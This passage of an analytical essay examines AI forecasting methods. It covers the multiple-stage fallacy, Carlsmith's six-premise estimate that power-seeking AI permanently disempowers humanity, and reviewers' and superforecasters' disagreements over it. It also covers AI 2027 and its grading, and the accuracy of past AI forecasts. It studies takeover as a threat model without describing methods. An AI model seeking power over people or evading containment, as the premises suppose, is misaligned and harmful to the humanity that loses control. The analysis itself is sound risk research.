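Yudkowsky went further, calling the whole approach "a doomed methodology" and advising people never to use it. That seems too strong, because some outcomes do require many things to happen, and a forecaster who refuses to list them may overlook this. Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes Yudkowsky's original text, which puts the failure to use conditional probabilities "first and foremost" among the causes of the error. Forecasters can correct that mistake without giving up the method.

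### Carlsmith's six premises

The most useful test case in AI comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), which estimated the chance that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. Joseph Carlsmith, who then worked for Open Philanthropy, considered systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or political strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could gain from having power over people. He called them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". A system could qualify without being general AI, because it needs to excel only at some such tasks.

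He gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
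| 4. Some systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith tried to set each probability on the assumption that the earlier premises were true. He gave the fourth premise 65% because, once the second and third are true, the chance of very damaging failures "goes up a lot". He was less sure that such failures would grow into a complete loss of control, because he thought people might well contain a disaster costing a trillion dollars, or about as much as six Hurricane Katrinas.

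He also listed weaknesses in his method: people find it hard to imagine learning that the earlier premises are true, extra premises tend to lower the result, and the conclusion can be true even if a premise is false. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. The product of the probabilities is therefore a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, and he would have added a percentage point or two to allow for such cases.

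As a check, he cut the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admitted that this is weak support, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

The result is also very sensitive to the inputs. It ranged from about 1% to about 40% when Carlsmith used low and high values for the premises, and he said his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. In May 2022 he raised his overall figure to more than 10% but published no new figures for the separate premises. Raising any of them would raise the product, so a reader can't tell which premises he had changed his mind about.

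### Where the reviewers disagreed

Twelve reviewers, several of them philosophers or AI researchers, answered the same questions. Their instructions, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, asked for rough probabilities because these are "preferable to words" such as "plausible". The reviewers' overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%, with a median of about 3%. The philosopher David Thorstad gave the lowest estimate, putting the third premise at 0.1% and the fifth at 0.5%.

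The highest probability, 77%, came from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he got this figure from the three-premise version and thought it was still a bit too low.

Open Philanthropy later paid for superforecasters to go through the argument too. They worked alone, then questioned each other's views as a team, and made their last updates in May 2023. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* gives their median forecast for each premise.

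| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible and affordable | 65% | 80% | 85% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| 3. Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 58% | 90% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 95% |
| 5. Permanent loss of power | 40% | 5% | 95% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 100% |
| Product | 5% | 0.2% | 69% |
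| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% | More than 77% |

The superforecasters gave catastrophe a lower overall probability than Carlsmith did because of their estimates for the later premises. Multiplying the first three premises gives 42% for the superforecasters and 21% for Carlsmith, so they thought the world was twice as likely to reach the dangerous stage. Once it was reached, they thought catastrophe was about 50 times less likely than he did. An argument with them should therefore be about whether people can contain AI systems that have started to do serious harm, not about how soon powerful AI will arrive.

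Part of the gap comes from the sixth premise, which concerns how bad it would be for humanity to lose power to AI. Carlsmith considers this largely an ethical question, and skill at predicting elections and wars doesn't help much in answering it.

Probability estimates also depend on how the outcome is defined. The superforecasters gave an 80% probability to APS systems by 2070 but only 40% to AGI by 2070. The figures are compatible because the thresholds differ, though Carlsmith wasn't sure the difference justified so large a gap.

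Their numbers also show slight signs of the multiple-stage fallacy. The superforecasters' direct estimate of 1% is five times the product of their medians. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the original reviewers and later a co-author of *AI 2027*, gave an overall estimate of 65%, while his six figures multiply to 44%. Both direct estimates are higher than the products, as Yudkowsky's criticism predicts. But each of the superforecasters' medians may come from a different person, so their product may not match anyone's opinion, and Kokotajlo may have been counting dangers outside the six premises.

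Carlsmith said the superforecasters' answers had changed his view only a little. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, and he was unsure how far to trust their numbers on long-term questions, where their record is less proven. It is too early to know whether he should have given their answers more weight.

### One in 64

Soares suspected that the length of Carlsmith's list had largely determined his answer. If people try to look reasonably uncertain about every step, they will say something like 50% each time. An argument with n steps then gives a probability of about 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever its subject. Carlsmith's 5% falls between the results for six steps (about 1.6%) and three steps (12.5%).

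Soares found a milder form of the effect in his own estimates. He had got 77% from three premises, guessed that using six would give a lower answer, and then got 69%. But the effect can't explain the lowest estimates, because hedging towards the middle wouldn't produce 0.00002%, and the superforecasters' 5% for the fifth premise was a confident judgment that people would keep control.

Soares proposed using conditional probabilities that become more extreme at later steps. If the first two steps of a detailed forecast come true, the forecaster was probably right about something important, so the later steps deserve more confidence. Carlsmith accepts this in his replies to Soares and suggests making the cause the steps share a separate premise, such as that AI progress will be very fast or that governments are generally incompetent.

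Soares also objected to how Carlsmith had restated the argument as one for survival. Carlsmith's version lists six steps that could fail, and any one failure is enough for survival. This naturally gives a high chance of survival, about 95%. Soares proposed an argument in which survival requires everything to go right. Humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy technical problem (75%) and a competent research community (60%). These illustrative figures give a 22.5% chance of survival.

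Survival can't have a probability of both 95% and 22.5%, so at least one of the arguments must be wrong. Carlsmith replied that people might survive without all three of Soares's conditions, for instance if a mediocre research community solved an easy problem. This is a good reply to Soares's list, but Yudkowsky and Soares make the same objection to lists like Carlsmith's, that the outcome may not need every step. Carlsmith thought his own list less vulnerable to this objection, because almost any story of this kind of catastrophe includes enormous damage and a loss of control.

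He argued that some claims have more separate requirements than others. Winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning during a shark attack requires three nearly unrelated events, so a forecaster should multiply their probabilities. The hard part is dividing a claim into the right number of steps.

They disagreed most about how the fourth step affects the fifth. Carlsmith expected a disaster that killed 50 million people to lead to research bans and intense international cooperation, which would make a complete loss of control less likely. Soares predicted that governments would waste any warning short of that, as he thought they were wasting the lesson of the coronavirus pandemic. He also thought an AI able to do a trillion dollars of damage would probably be able to kill everyone, so the world might never get a warning of that size. Carlsmith had some sympathy with this point and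 said he was thinking of changing his figure for the fifth step. Raising it from 40% to 80% would alone have brought his total to 10%, so a change to this figure may account for part of his later revision.

### Does splitting up a forecast make it more accurate?

Nobody can score Carlsmith's forecast for decades unless the catastrophe happens first, so a test of the method needs questions that resolve sooner. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on language models in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*. They gave four models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 100 yes-or-no questions that resolved in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. Each model answered every question once in response to a plain request for a probability and once in response to each of 37 altered prompts.

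Three of those prompts used some form of decomposition. The table shows how those three and one other prompt changed the Brier score, where lower is better. For comparison, the four models' average scores were between 0.208 and 0.227, and answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25.

| Prompt | Change in Brier score | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Time decomposition | 0.008 better | No |
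| Event decomposition | 0.007 worse | No |
| Fermi estimate (building an answer from rough component estimates) | 0.008 worse | No |
| Bayesian reasoning (revising a starting probability in light of evidence) | 0.030 worse | Yes |

In a second study, which added two reasoning models, Schoenegger and colleagues tried a prompt that superforecasters had written. The model had to think of two or three related statements, give new odds for the event if each were true, and then settle on a final figure. This process is fairly close to the conditional thinking that the chain rule requires, but the prompt made the forecasts worse by 0.023. Asking models how often similar events had happened seemed to help a little in the first study, but only in the simpler of two analyses.

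These results do not support the idea that splitting up a question improves a forecast by itself. However, they are a poor test of careful decomposition. Some of the questions, such as whether a French weather station would be warmer a week later, have no steps to find. The results also come from adding a line to a prompt, rather than from spending hours looking for shared causes.

The models are also old. According to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), individual AI forecasters had steadily improved by May of that year but still trailed the best human forecasters on Metaculus. At least one newer system readily reasons in steps. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes an AI forecaster that gave a 7% chance of respiratory infections in the United States halving by 2040, citing a "tough conjunctive chain of requirements". These included a way to beat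 more than 200 cold viruses and enough time for trials, approval and mass use. The requirements are linked, because regulators and buyers would presumably move faster if such a product worked, so the reliability of the 7% depends partly on whether it accounts for that link.

The better-supported reason to split up a forecast is that it shows people where they disagree, as it did with Carlsmith and the superforecasters.

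### A procedure for published scenarios

A reader can apply the following steps to any published AI scenario. The example is again the company that automates its programming by 2028 and its AI research by 2030, then builds general AI by 2033, but the figures are less tidy this time.

1. **Estimate the outcome directly.** Before studying the story, write down a probability for the event that matters, with its deadline. Here that is general AI by 2033, built by anyone. Suppose the answer is 45%.

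2. **Keep only the steps that the story needs.** Cross out names, places and other scenery. Split any step that hides two separate requirements, and merge steps that nearly always happen together.

3. **Look for a shared cause and treat it as a separate question.** In this story it is whether today's training methods still have plenty of room to improve. Suppose that has a 50% chance.

4. **Estimate each step as if the earlier ones were already in the news.** Ask what they would have taught you, and whether they would have provoked a reaction. Suppose the three steps get 90%, 70% and 80% if the methods have room to improve, and 50%, 10% and 20% if they don't.

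5. **Multiply within each case, then combine the cases.** The first case gives 50% and the second 1%, so the story has a probability of 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 1%, or about 26%. Averaging each step over the two cases before multiplying would have given only 14%.

6. **Add the other routes.** Another company might get there first, or general AI might arrive without automated research. If there is a 10% chance that it arrives by 2033 in some way that doesn't fit the story, the total is 36%. Count only cases that the story leaves out.

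7. **Argue for the opposite outcome just as carefully.** Write the most convincing account of a world without general AI in 2033, add the other ways that could happen, and estimate the total. If it comes to 75%, the two figures add up to 111% and at least one of them is too high. Then go back to the 45% from the start and find out which step explains the difference. The direct estimate may be the better one.

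8. **Change the doubtful inputs and report the range.** If the chance that today's methods have plenty of room to improve is 30%, the total falls to 26%, and if it is 70%, the total rises to 46%. A 20-point change in any single step within either case moves the total by less than that, so the reader should look first for evidence about the training methods.

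## AI 2027, a detailed scenario with numbers attached

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a story about a fictional American company called OpenBrain. In March 2027 OpenBrain develops a "superhuman coder", an AI that does the work of the best human programmer faster and more cheaply. *AI 2027* has superintelligence, an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, arriving by December. China also steals a model, and a whistleblower goes to the New York Times. The story then splits into a "race" ending and a more hopeful "slowdown" ending.

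### Writing the story twice

The authors wrote the first few months of the story, then the next few, until they reached an ending. They then discarded that draft and wrote another. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 readers. The blogger Scott Alexander, one of the five authors, rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

They wrote a concrete scenario because they found most claims about the future "frustratingly vague". Working through a whole course of events made them notice questions they had missed, and specific claims would let people check years later who had been right. They also offered prizes for the best rival scenarios.

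Eli Lifland, another co-author, said in the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working through a specific hypothesis is valuable even if it is unlikely. The team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail.

AI 2027 is equally detailed throughout, but its authors are less confident about the later events. They based 2025 and 2026 largely on extending existing trends, and say those years are much better grounded than what follows. By late 2027 they are guessing at the strategy of AI systems more capable than people, which they compare to predicting the moves of a far better chess player. These warnings are in expandable boxes beside the story, so it is easy to read about November 2027 with as much confidence as March 2026.

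### The most likely year and the median

The story gives each event a single date, but the research published with it gives probability distributions over many dates. One forecast covers when a superhuman coder will arrive. Another covers how long it would then take to reach superintelligence, assuming the coder arrives in March 2027. The authors call the story's pace during 2027 roughly their median guess, but think progress could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster, so that year's events might take as little as ten weeks or as long as five years.

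The foreword gives no probability for the story as a whole. A paragraph added in November 2025 says that 2027 was the authors' "modal (most likely) year" for AGI when they published, and that their medians were somewhat later. An invented forecast shows how both can be true:

| AGI first arrives in | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 18% | 23% |
| 2028 | 14% | 37% |
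| 2029 | 11% | 48% |
| 2030 | 9% | 57% |
| 2031–2035 | 23% | 80% |
| Later or never | 20% | 100% |

The most likely year for AGI to arrive, or the mode, is 2027. The median, the date by which AGI has a 50% chance of having arrived, is in 2030. Someone with this forecast can truthfully call 2027 the most likely year while giving a 77% chance that AGI won't exist by the end of it. The distribution is lopsided because AGI can't arrive before today but could arrive decades after 2027.

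The authors' organisation, the AI Futures Project, later published the history of two of their forecasts in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when work on the first draft began in January 2024, and 2028 by publication. Lifland's fell from 2038 to 2031 over the same period. The scenario's 2027 date for AGI therefore matched Kokotajlo's median at first but was a year earlier than it by publication, and it was always well before Lifland's. For the other three authors, there is only the joint statement about the mode.

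Confusing the mode with the median made later changes look larger than they were. If the whole distribution in the table moved one year later, the mode would become 2028 and the median 2031. A journalist who compared the old mode with the new median would report a four-year delay. The AI Futures Project says that the Guardian, the Independent and others made this kind of comparison when they covered its new forecasts. Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030. The newspapers had the direction right, and the project admits that it hadn't displayed its old medians very prominently. In the comments on *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the team reports that it contacted each publication and that only one replied, denying any mistake.

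### "Unrealistically smooth"

In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute praised the scenario but called it "unrealistically smooth". He thought that choosing the most plausible next step each time leads to the planning fallacy, the habit of planning as if nothing will go wrong. Something usually goes wrong over 30 months, perhaps tariffs on chips, a war over Taiwan or a scandal involving an important chief executive. Harms thought some surprises could speed AI up, but by less than others could slow it down.

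A scenario that assumes the most likely outcome at every step can give a date that is much too early. Suppose a project has ten steps, each with a 70% chance of taking one month and a 30% chance of taking four, and the delays are independent. Each step will most likely take one month, so the scenario lasts ten months. That sequence is more likely than any other, but its probability is only 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. The most likely number of delays is three, which makes the most likely total 19 months.

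Harms saw that this is hard to fix. Adding a few strange events would make the story more realistic in general, but each particular event would probably not happen. He predicted that people would look back on *AI 2027* as too fast, and wished the authors had warned of this more visibly. Their added paragraph about modes and medians gives that warning about the date, and they defend the plot with the trade-off that Lifland described.

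Harms also disagreed with specific parts of the story. In the scenario, OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but he expected the leading laboratories to stay close together. He doubted that China would suddenly "wake up" in mid-2026 and bring its AI research under state control. The authors' later grading of the scenario supported him on both points.

### The curve behind the date

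In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, the blogger titotal (2025) objected to the research meant to support the date. As *The practical value of flawed models* explains, much of the critique concerns an assumption about time horizons. An AI system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they would take a person.

If the horizon grows exponentially, each doubling takes the same amount of time. *AI 2027*'s forecast gave weight to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling is quicker than the last. A one-hour horizon that doubles every four months would reach a working year, about 2,000 hours, after 11 doublings, or 44 months. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, it would get there in about 27 months. The formula then gives an infinite horizon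 after 40 months, even if the starting horizon is one second. A forecaster who uses such a curve therefore needs good evidence that growth is speeding up, because the shape of the curve can matter more than today's measurements.

Lifland checked the critique for errors before it appeared and had already released an updated model. titotal thought the update answered some of the objections but not most of them. In July 2025 the authors added a note to *AI 2027* saying that their latest changes moved the median date for a superhuman coder 1.5 years later, while keeping 2027 "as a serious possibility". *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* argues that titotal's critique in several places demanded too close a match between the model and past data.

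titotal was right that the model was fragile, since corrections could move its answer by a year and a half within months of publication. But Lifland had never fully trusted it. Its two versions gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, and he had put his own at 2030 in case the model was missing something. In August 2026 he wrote that 2030 looked closer to the truth. By then the AI Futures Project was describing disagreement over superexponential growth as one of the "huge weaknesses" of forecasting from time horizons, and it gave most weight to a different method.

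### How the pace score works

In early 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compared the scenario's claims about 2025 with what had happened.

| Claim | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) |
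| Leading US company's lead over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

For each numerical claim, they estimated the pace of real progress relative to the scenario. If a quantity reaches some level six months after publication in the scenario but takes nine months in reality, the pace is 6/9, or 67%. OpenAI's valuation took about six months to reach a level that it reached in about two months in the scenario, so its pace was roughly a third.

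The overall score was about 65%, meaning that the trends the authors measured moved about two-thirds as far as expected, not that 65% of the claims came true. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives 32 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would take about 49 months and arrive in mid-2029. The authors expect growth in computing power to slow, which would delay superintelligence to about mid-2030.

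The score depends on how the results are combined. Seven of the 15 numerical claims were about computing power, so they averaged within categories first. This gave between 58% and 66%, which they used as their headline figure. Averaging the claims individually would have given 75%, and the median claim scored 84%.

It also depends on which forecast they compared with reality. Coding time horizons, as measured by METR, were growing at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the authors' model, but at only 66% of the pace of the curve originally printed in April 2025, which contained an error.

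Uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up software research, had the oddest result. One of the graders, commenting on the blog Second Thoughts, said it scored only 17% mainly because the team had changed its mind about how large uplift was to begin with. AI 2027 came out before a METR trial found that AI tools made experienced programmers slower. The team then lowered its estimate for early 2025, so by the end of the year uplift had only risen to about the level the team had originally assumed for the start. Uplift was still lower than the scenario predicted, but much of the gap came from overestimating the starting level.

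In August 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario again and put the pace at roughly 70 to 90%, and Kokotajlo used about 75% when he updated his own forecast. These figures aren't directly comparable with the original 65%, because the project had dropped the older claims, including mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had been among the worst results, and late-2025 computing power, among the better ones. The project said the scenario's biggest error was now about how much the public cares about AI, which had hardly changed in the survey used to measure it. It also said that "China Wakes Up", the section on mid-2026, looked like a miss.

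The grade also depends on which trends are used. The technology writer Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. Using figures on how OpenAI's staff used AI, he finds that the length of real tasks AI completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the scenario implied. A grade based on real tasks would probably be lower than 75%, though he had no comparable data from Anthropic.

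### Why pace isn't calibration

Nobody can check the story's calibration, because its claims have no probabilities. If two people had published the same story, one calling it 60% likely and the other 2%, they would get identical pace scores.

Pace scores also give partial credit when a predicted event is late. As a yes-or-no forecast, "a $500 billion valuation by June 2025" was wrong, and anyone who had put 90% on it would have received a bad Brier score. The pace score counts it as partial progress. That is reasonable for judging whether the world is heading in the direction the scenario describes, and the authors use it this way, adjusting their forecasts to be faster or slower according to the result.

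A perfect forecaster who tells the most likely story should expect a score below 100%, for the reason Harms gave. In April 2025, Lifland's median forecast for a superhuman coder was about 63 months away, while the story had one arriving in 23. If progress were steady and his median exactly right, the story's pace score would be about 37%. The 65% result was therefore slower than the story but faster than Lifland's median implied.

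The probability distributions could be scored as usual, but they cover a few closely linked events whose outcomes aren't known yet. Brendan Halstead, the newest forecaster on the team, gives a 60% chance of an "Automated Coder", an AI that its maker values more than all its human programmers, by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. Even after both dates have passed, his calibration will be hard to judge from two forecasts about the same event.

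### Forecasts that moved both ways

The authors first moved their median dates for AGI later, then earlier. They define AGI strictly, as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
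| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their medians about a year and a half earlier, mostly because coding systems had improved faster than they expected. New measurements suggested that time horizons were doubling about every four months, rather than the 5.5 months they had assumed. Kokotajlo also decided that an Automated Coder would need a time horizon of only one year, instead of three, because a new Claude model had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

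The August update relied more on coding uplift. In its simplest version, the method assumes that the extra speed AI provides, which is uplift minus one, doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that AI currently made programmers twice as fast, that the extra speed doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to 20 times normal speed. The extra speed would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings. At five months each, they would take about 21 months, which gives an estimate of May 2028 for the Automated Coder.

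The first of those inputs is very uncertain. If AI made programmers only 4% faster, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible figure, the same calculation would give 44 months, putting the date in 2030. Two other methods, based on time horizons and company revenue, gave dates close to his main estimate, which he found somewhat encouraging. But the same people chose the inputs for all three methods, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

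From the August update on, all the forecasts were also conditional on AI advancing as fast as is technically feasible. The authors had never agreed whether their earlier dates allowed for governments slowing AI down, and some had assumed they didn't. The condition makes the forecasts clearer, but it excludes many of the setbacks that Harms had in mind. Part of any difference from earlier medians may also come from this condition.

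Later reports suggest still shorter timelines. In October, Sözcü's *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı* reported that Kokotajlo gave superintelligence about a 50% chance by 2029. In November, the project published another update after METR's report on Anthropic. Mowshowitz agreed with its direction but presented his figure of under 50% for fully automated AI research in 2027 as a disagreement with the project, which implies that the project's figure was at least 50%. If so, the project's forecasters had become more confident in the scenario's schedule since publishing it, at least assuming nobody slows AI down.

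### The 2021 scenario

People trusted *AI 2027* partly because of an earlier scenario, Kokotajlo's August 2021 blog post "What 2026 Looks Like", which described the next five years of AI. *AI 2027* credits the post, written more than a year before ChatGPT, with foreseeing chatbots that reason step by step, models that improve by using more computing power on each answer, sweeping chip export controls and $100 million training runs.

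Alexander announced the new scenario in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, where he joked that Kokotajlo had got everything right and then listed exceptions. The 2021 post had predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports in mid-2024 and that AI would beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. It had also predicted a rise in AI propaganda, which didn't happen. The first two events came earlier than predicted, so Kokotajlo wasn't simply expecting everything too soon.

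These grades come from Kokotajlo's co-authors and a page he helped write, and they cover selected highlights. A stricter test would have someone outside the project judge every claim in the 2021 post, including the dull and the wrong ones. *AI 2027* says the earlier scenario "got many things wrong".

A scenario can also seem impressive because people singled it out after seeing which predictions came true. Suppose 100 people had written scenarios in 2021, each with a 3% chance of looking impressive by luck. There would be a 95% chance of at least one impressive scenario, and people would remember that one. Nobody knows how many comparable scenarios there were, or how many failed without being noticed. The specific claims about export controls and training costs are hard to attribute to luck alone, but we can't tell from them how much of the success was skill.

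*AI 2027* is a better test of Kokotajlo's skill because people knew in April 2025 which scenario to watch, so its results count whether they are good or bad. Similarly, the Good Judgment Project could trust its superforecasters more after they did well for a second year.

### What readers could check, and what they may have believed

Because the story includes specific quantities and months, outsiders could dispute its individual claims. Harms did so before the events, and a reader did so afterwards in a comment on the AI Futures Project's grading, objecting that the authors had never said what they meant by models being "frequently" updated. Even a very detailed scenario contains many vague words, and its authors have to decide whether the claims that use them came true.

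Readers may also have come away more certain than the authors intended. The title includes a year, and the story's dates are easier to remember than a probability distribution. Alexander's announcement had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", but several newspapers still implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. In late 2026 Mowshowitz worried that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 "as a baseline scenario rather than a possibility". Nobody seems to have tested how the story changed its readers' estimates, so it is unclear how much any excess certainty came from the story's detail, its title or the news coverage.

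Putting a probability on each claim would have helped. Users of the prediction market Manifold did this in *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?*. At one point they gave a 70% chance to the leading company's revenue reaching $45 billion, 48% to AI being able to do everything a computer science degree teaches, and 9% to China nationalising AI research. If those figures are right, the chance of all three happening by late 2026 is at most 9%, even though the revenue forecast on its own is probably right.

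## How numerical forecasts about AI have fared

Forecasters have made numerical predictions on a few hundred questions about AI whose answers are now known. Most of these questions were about a test score, a company's revenue or a count of supercomputers, because anyone can look those up within a few years. The answers show how far off careful forecasters have been and in which direction, though they don't settle when general AI will arrive.

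### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports on a 2022 contest in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast threats to humanity, from pandemics to AI. By September 2025, 38 of the contest's 172 questions had resolved. On four AI questions, both groups had thought the actual result unlikely. The table shows the probability each group gave to those results.

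| Measure | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU, multiple-choice exam questions in dozens of subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY, questions about long passages of text | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (July 2025) | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Scored as a yes-or-no forecast, the superforecasters' 2.3% for the Olympiad gets a Brier score of 0.95, close to the worst possible score of 1. The experts' 8.6% gets 0.84, which is also poor.

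Across all the resolved questions, however, the two groups were almost equally accurate, partly because experts did worse on climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide would be captured from the air, experts by more. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, so their better results on AI may reflect optimism about their own subjects rather than greater skill at forecasting.

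Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't clearly beat the rule that extended the trend.

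Forecasters also underestimated AI progress in an earlier contest, but the groups ranked differently. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) recounts that in mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, had superforecasters predict progress on benchmarks. They predicted too little, both then and in a follow-up contest for 2023, but still came closer than the AI experts. Together, the two contests give no good reason to prefer either kind of forecaster on AI.

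### An expert panel overtaken within weeks

In 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly collects forecasts from AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in the industry and superforecasters. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report that most of the panel's forecasts were far more cautious than AI company leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence. The experts also disagreed widely. Differences between them accounted for about half of the variation in the forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half.

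Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists to forecast the best score that AI would achieve on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a collection of very difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. Soon after the survey closed, the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025, reaching the experts' 2030 figure about five years early. The platform changes its problems over time, but the institute says the question will resolve at 33% or higher even if later sets are harder.

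The panel's forecasts were off, but by less than it seems. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so each was worth almost seven percentage points. When the panel made its forecasts, the four best models had solved one problem each, and three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 solved five. A model with a 20% chance of solving each problem would solve five or more about 16% of the time, and the chance that at least one model does so is higher when several are tested. A forecast of the best score should therefore be higher than a forecast of a typical score.

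The panel's next test was to forecast METR's 80% time horizon, the length of software task that an AI system completes four times out of five. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when the record was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the record at the end of the year were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results, with a time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes.

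That passed the public's forecast and left the experts' only 18 minutes ahead, with more than seven months to go. The experts' forecast was for December, so it could still prove right. But because a record can't fall, their forecast could now be too high by at most 18 minutes, while it could be too low by any amount. It implied that the record would double about every seven months, from 1.5 hours on 20 April to 3.4 hours at the end of December. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues had adopted a doubling time of about four months, which would have given more than six hours by the end of the year.

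### 421 people forecast 2025

A group that expected rapid progress predicted benchmark results more accurately. Around the end of 2024, 421 people answered a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes them as mostly junior people with some experience in AI, half of whom expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

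| Measure | When forecast | Median forecast for 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, faults in real software | 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, security competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, extremely hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
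| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. The starting scores include results from o3, an OpenAI model. People who answered before the survey included those results started from 55% on SWE-bench Verified and 2% on FrontierMath.

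The largest error was in the revenue forecasts. Part of it came from the starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters who explained their reasoning expected revenue to double or triple, which would have given at most $19.2 billion from the correct starting point, but it grew almost fivefold. One participant, reviewing her own forecasts on Planned Obsolescence, found that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. She noted that people usually complain of the reverse in AI forecasters.

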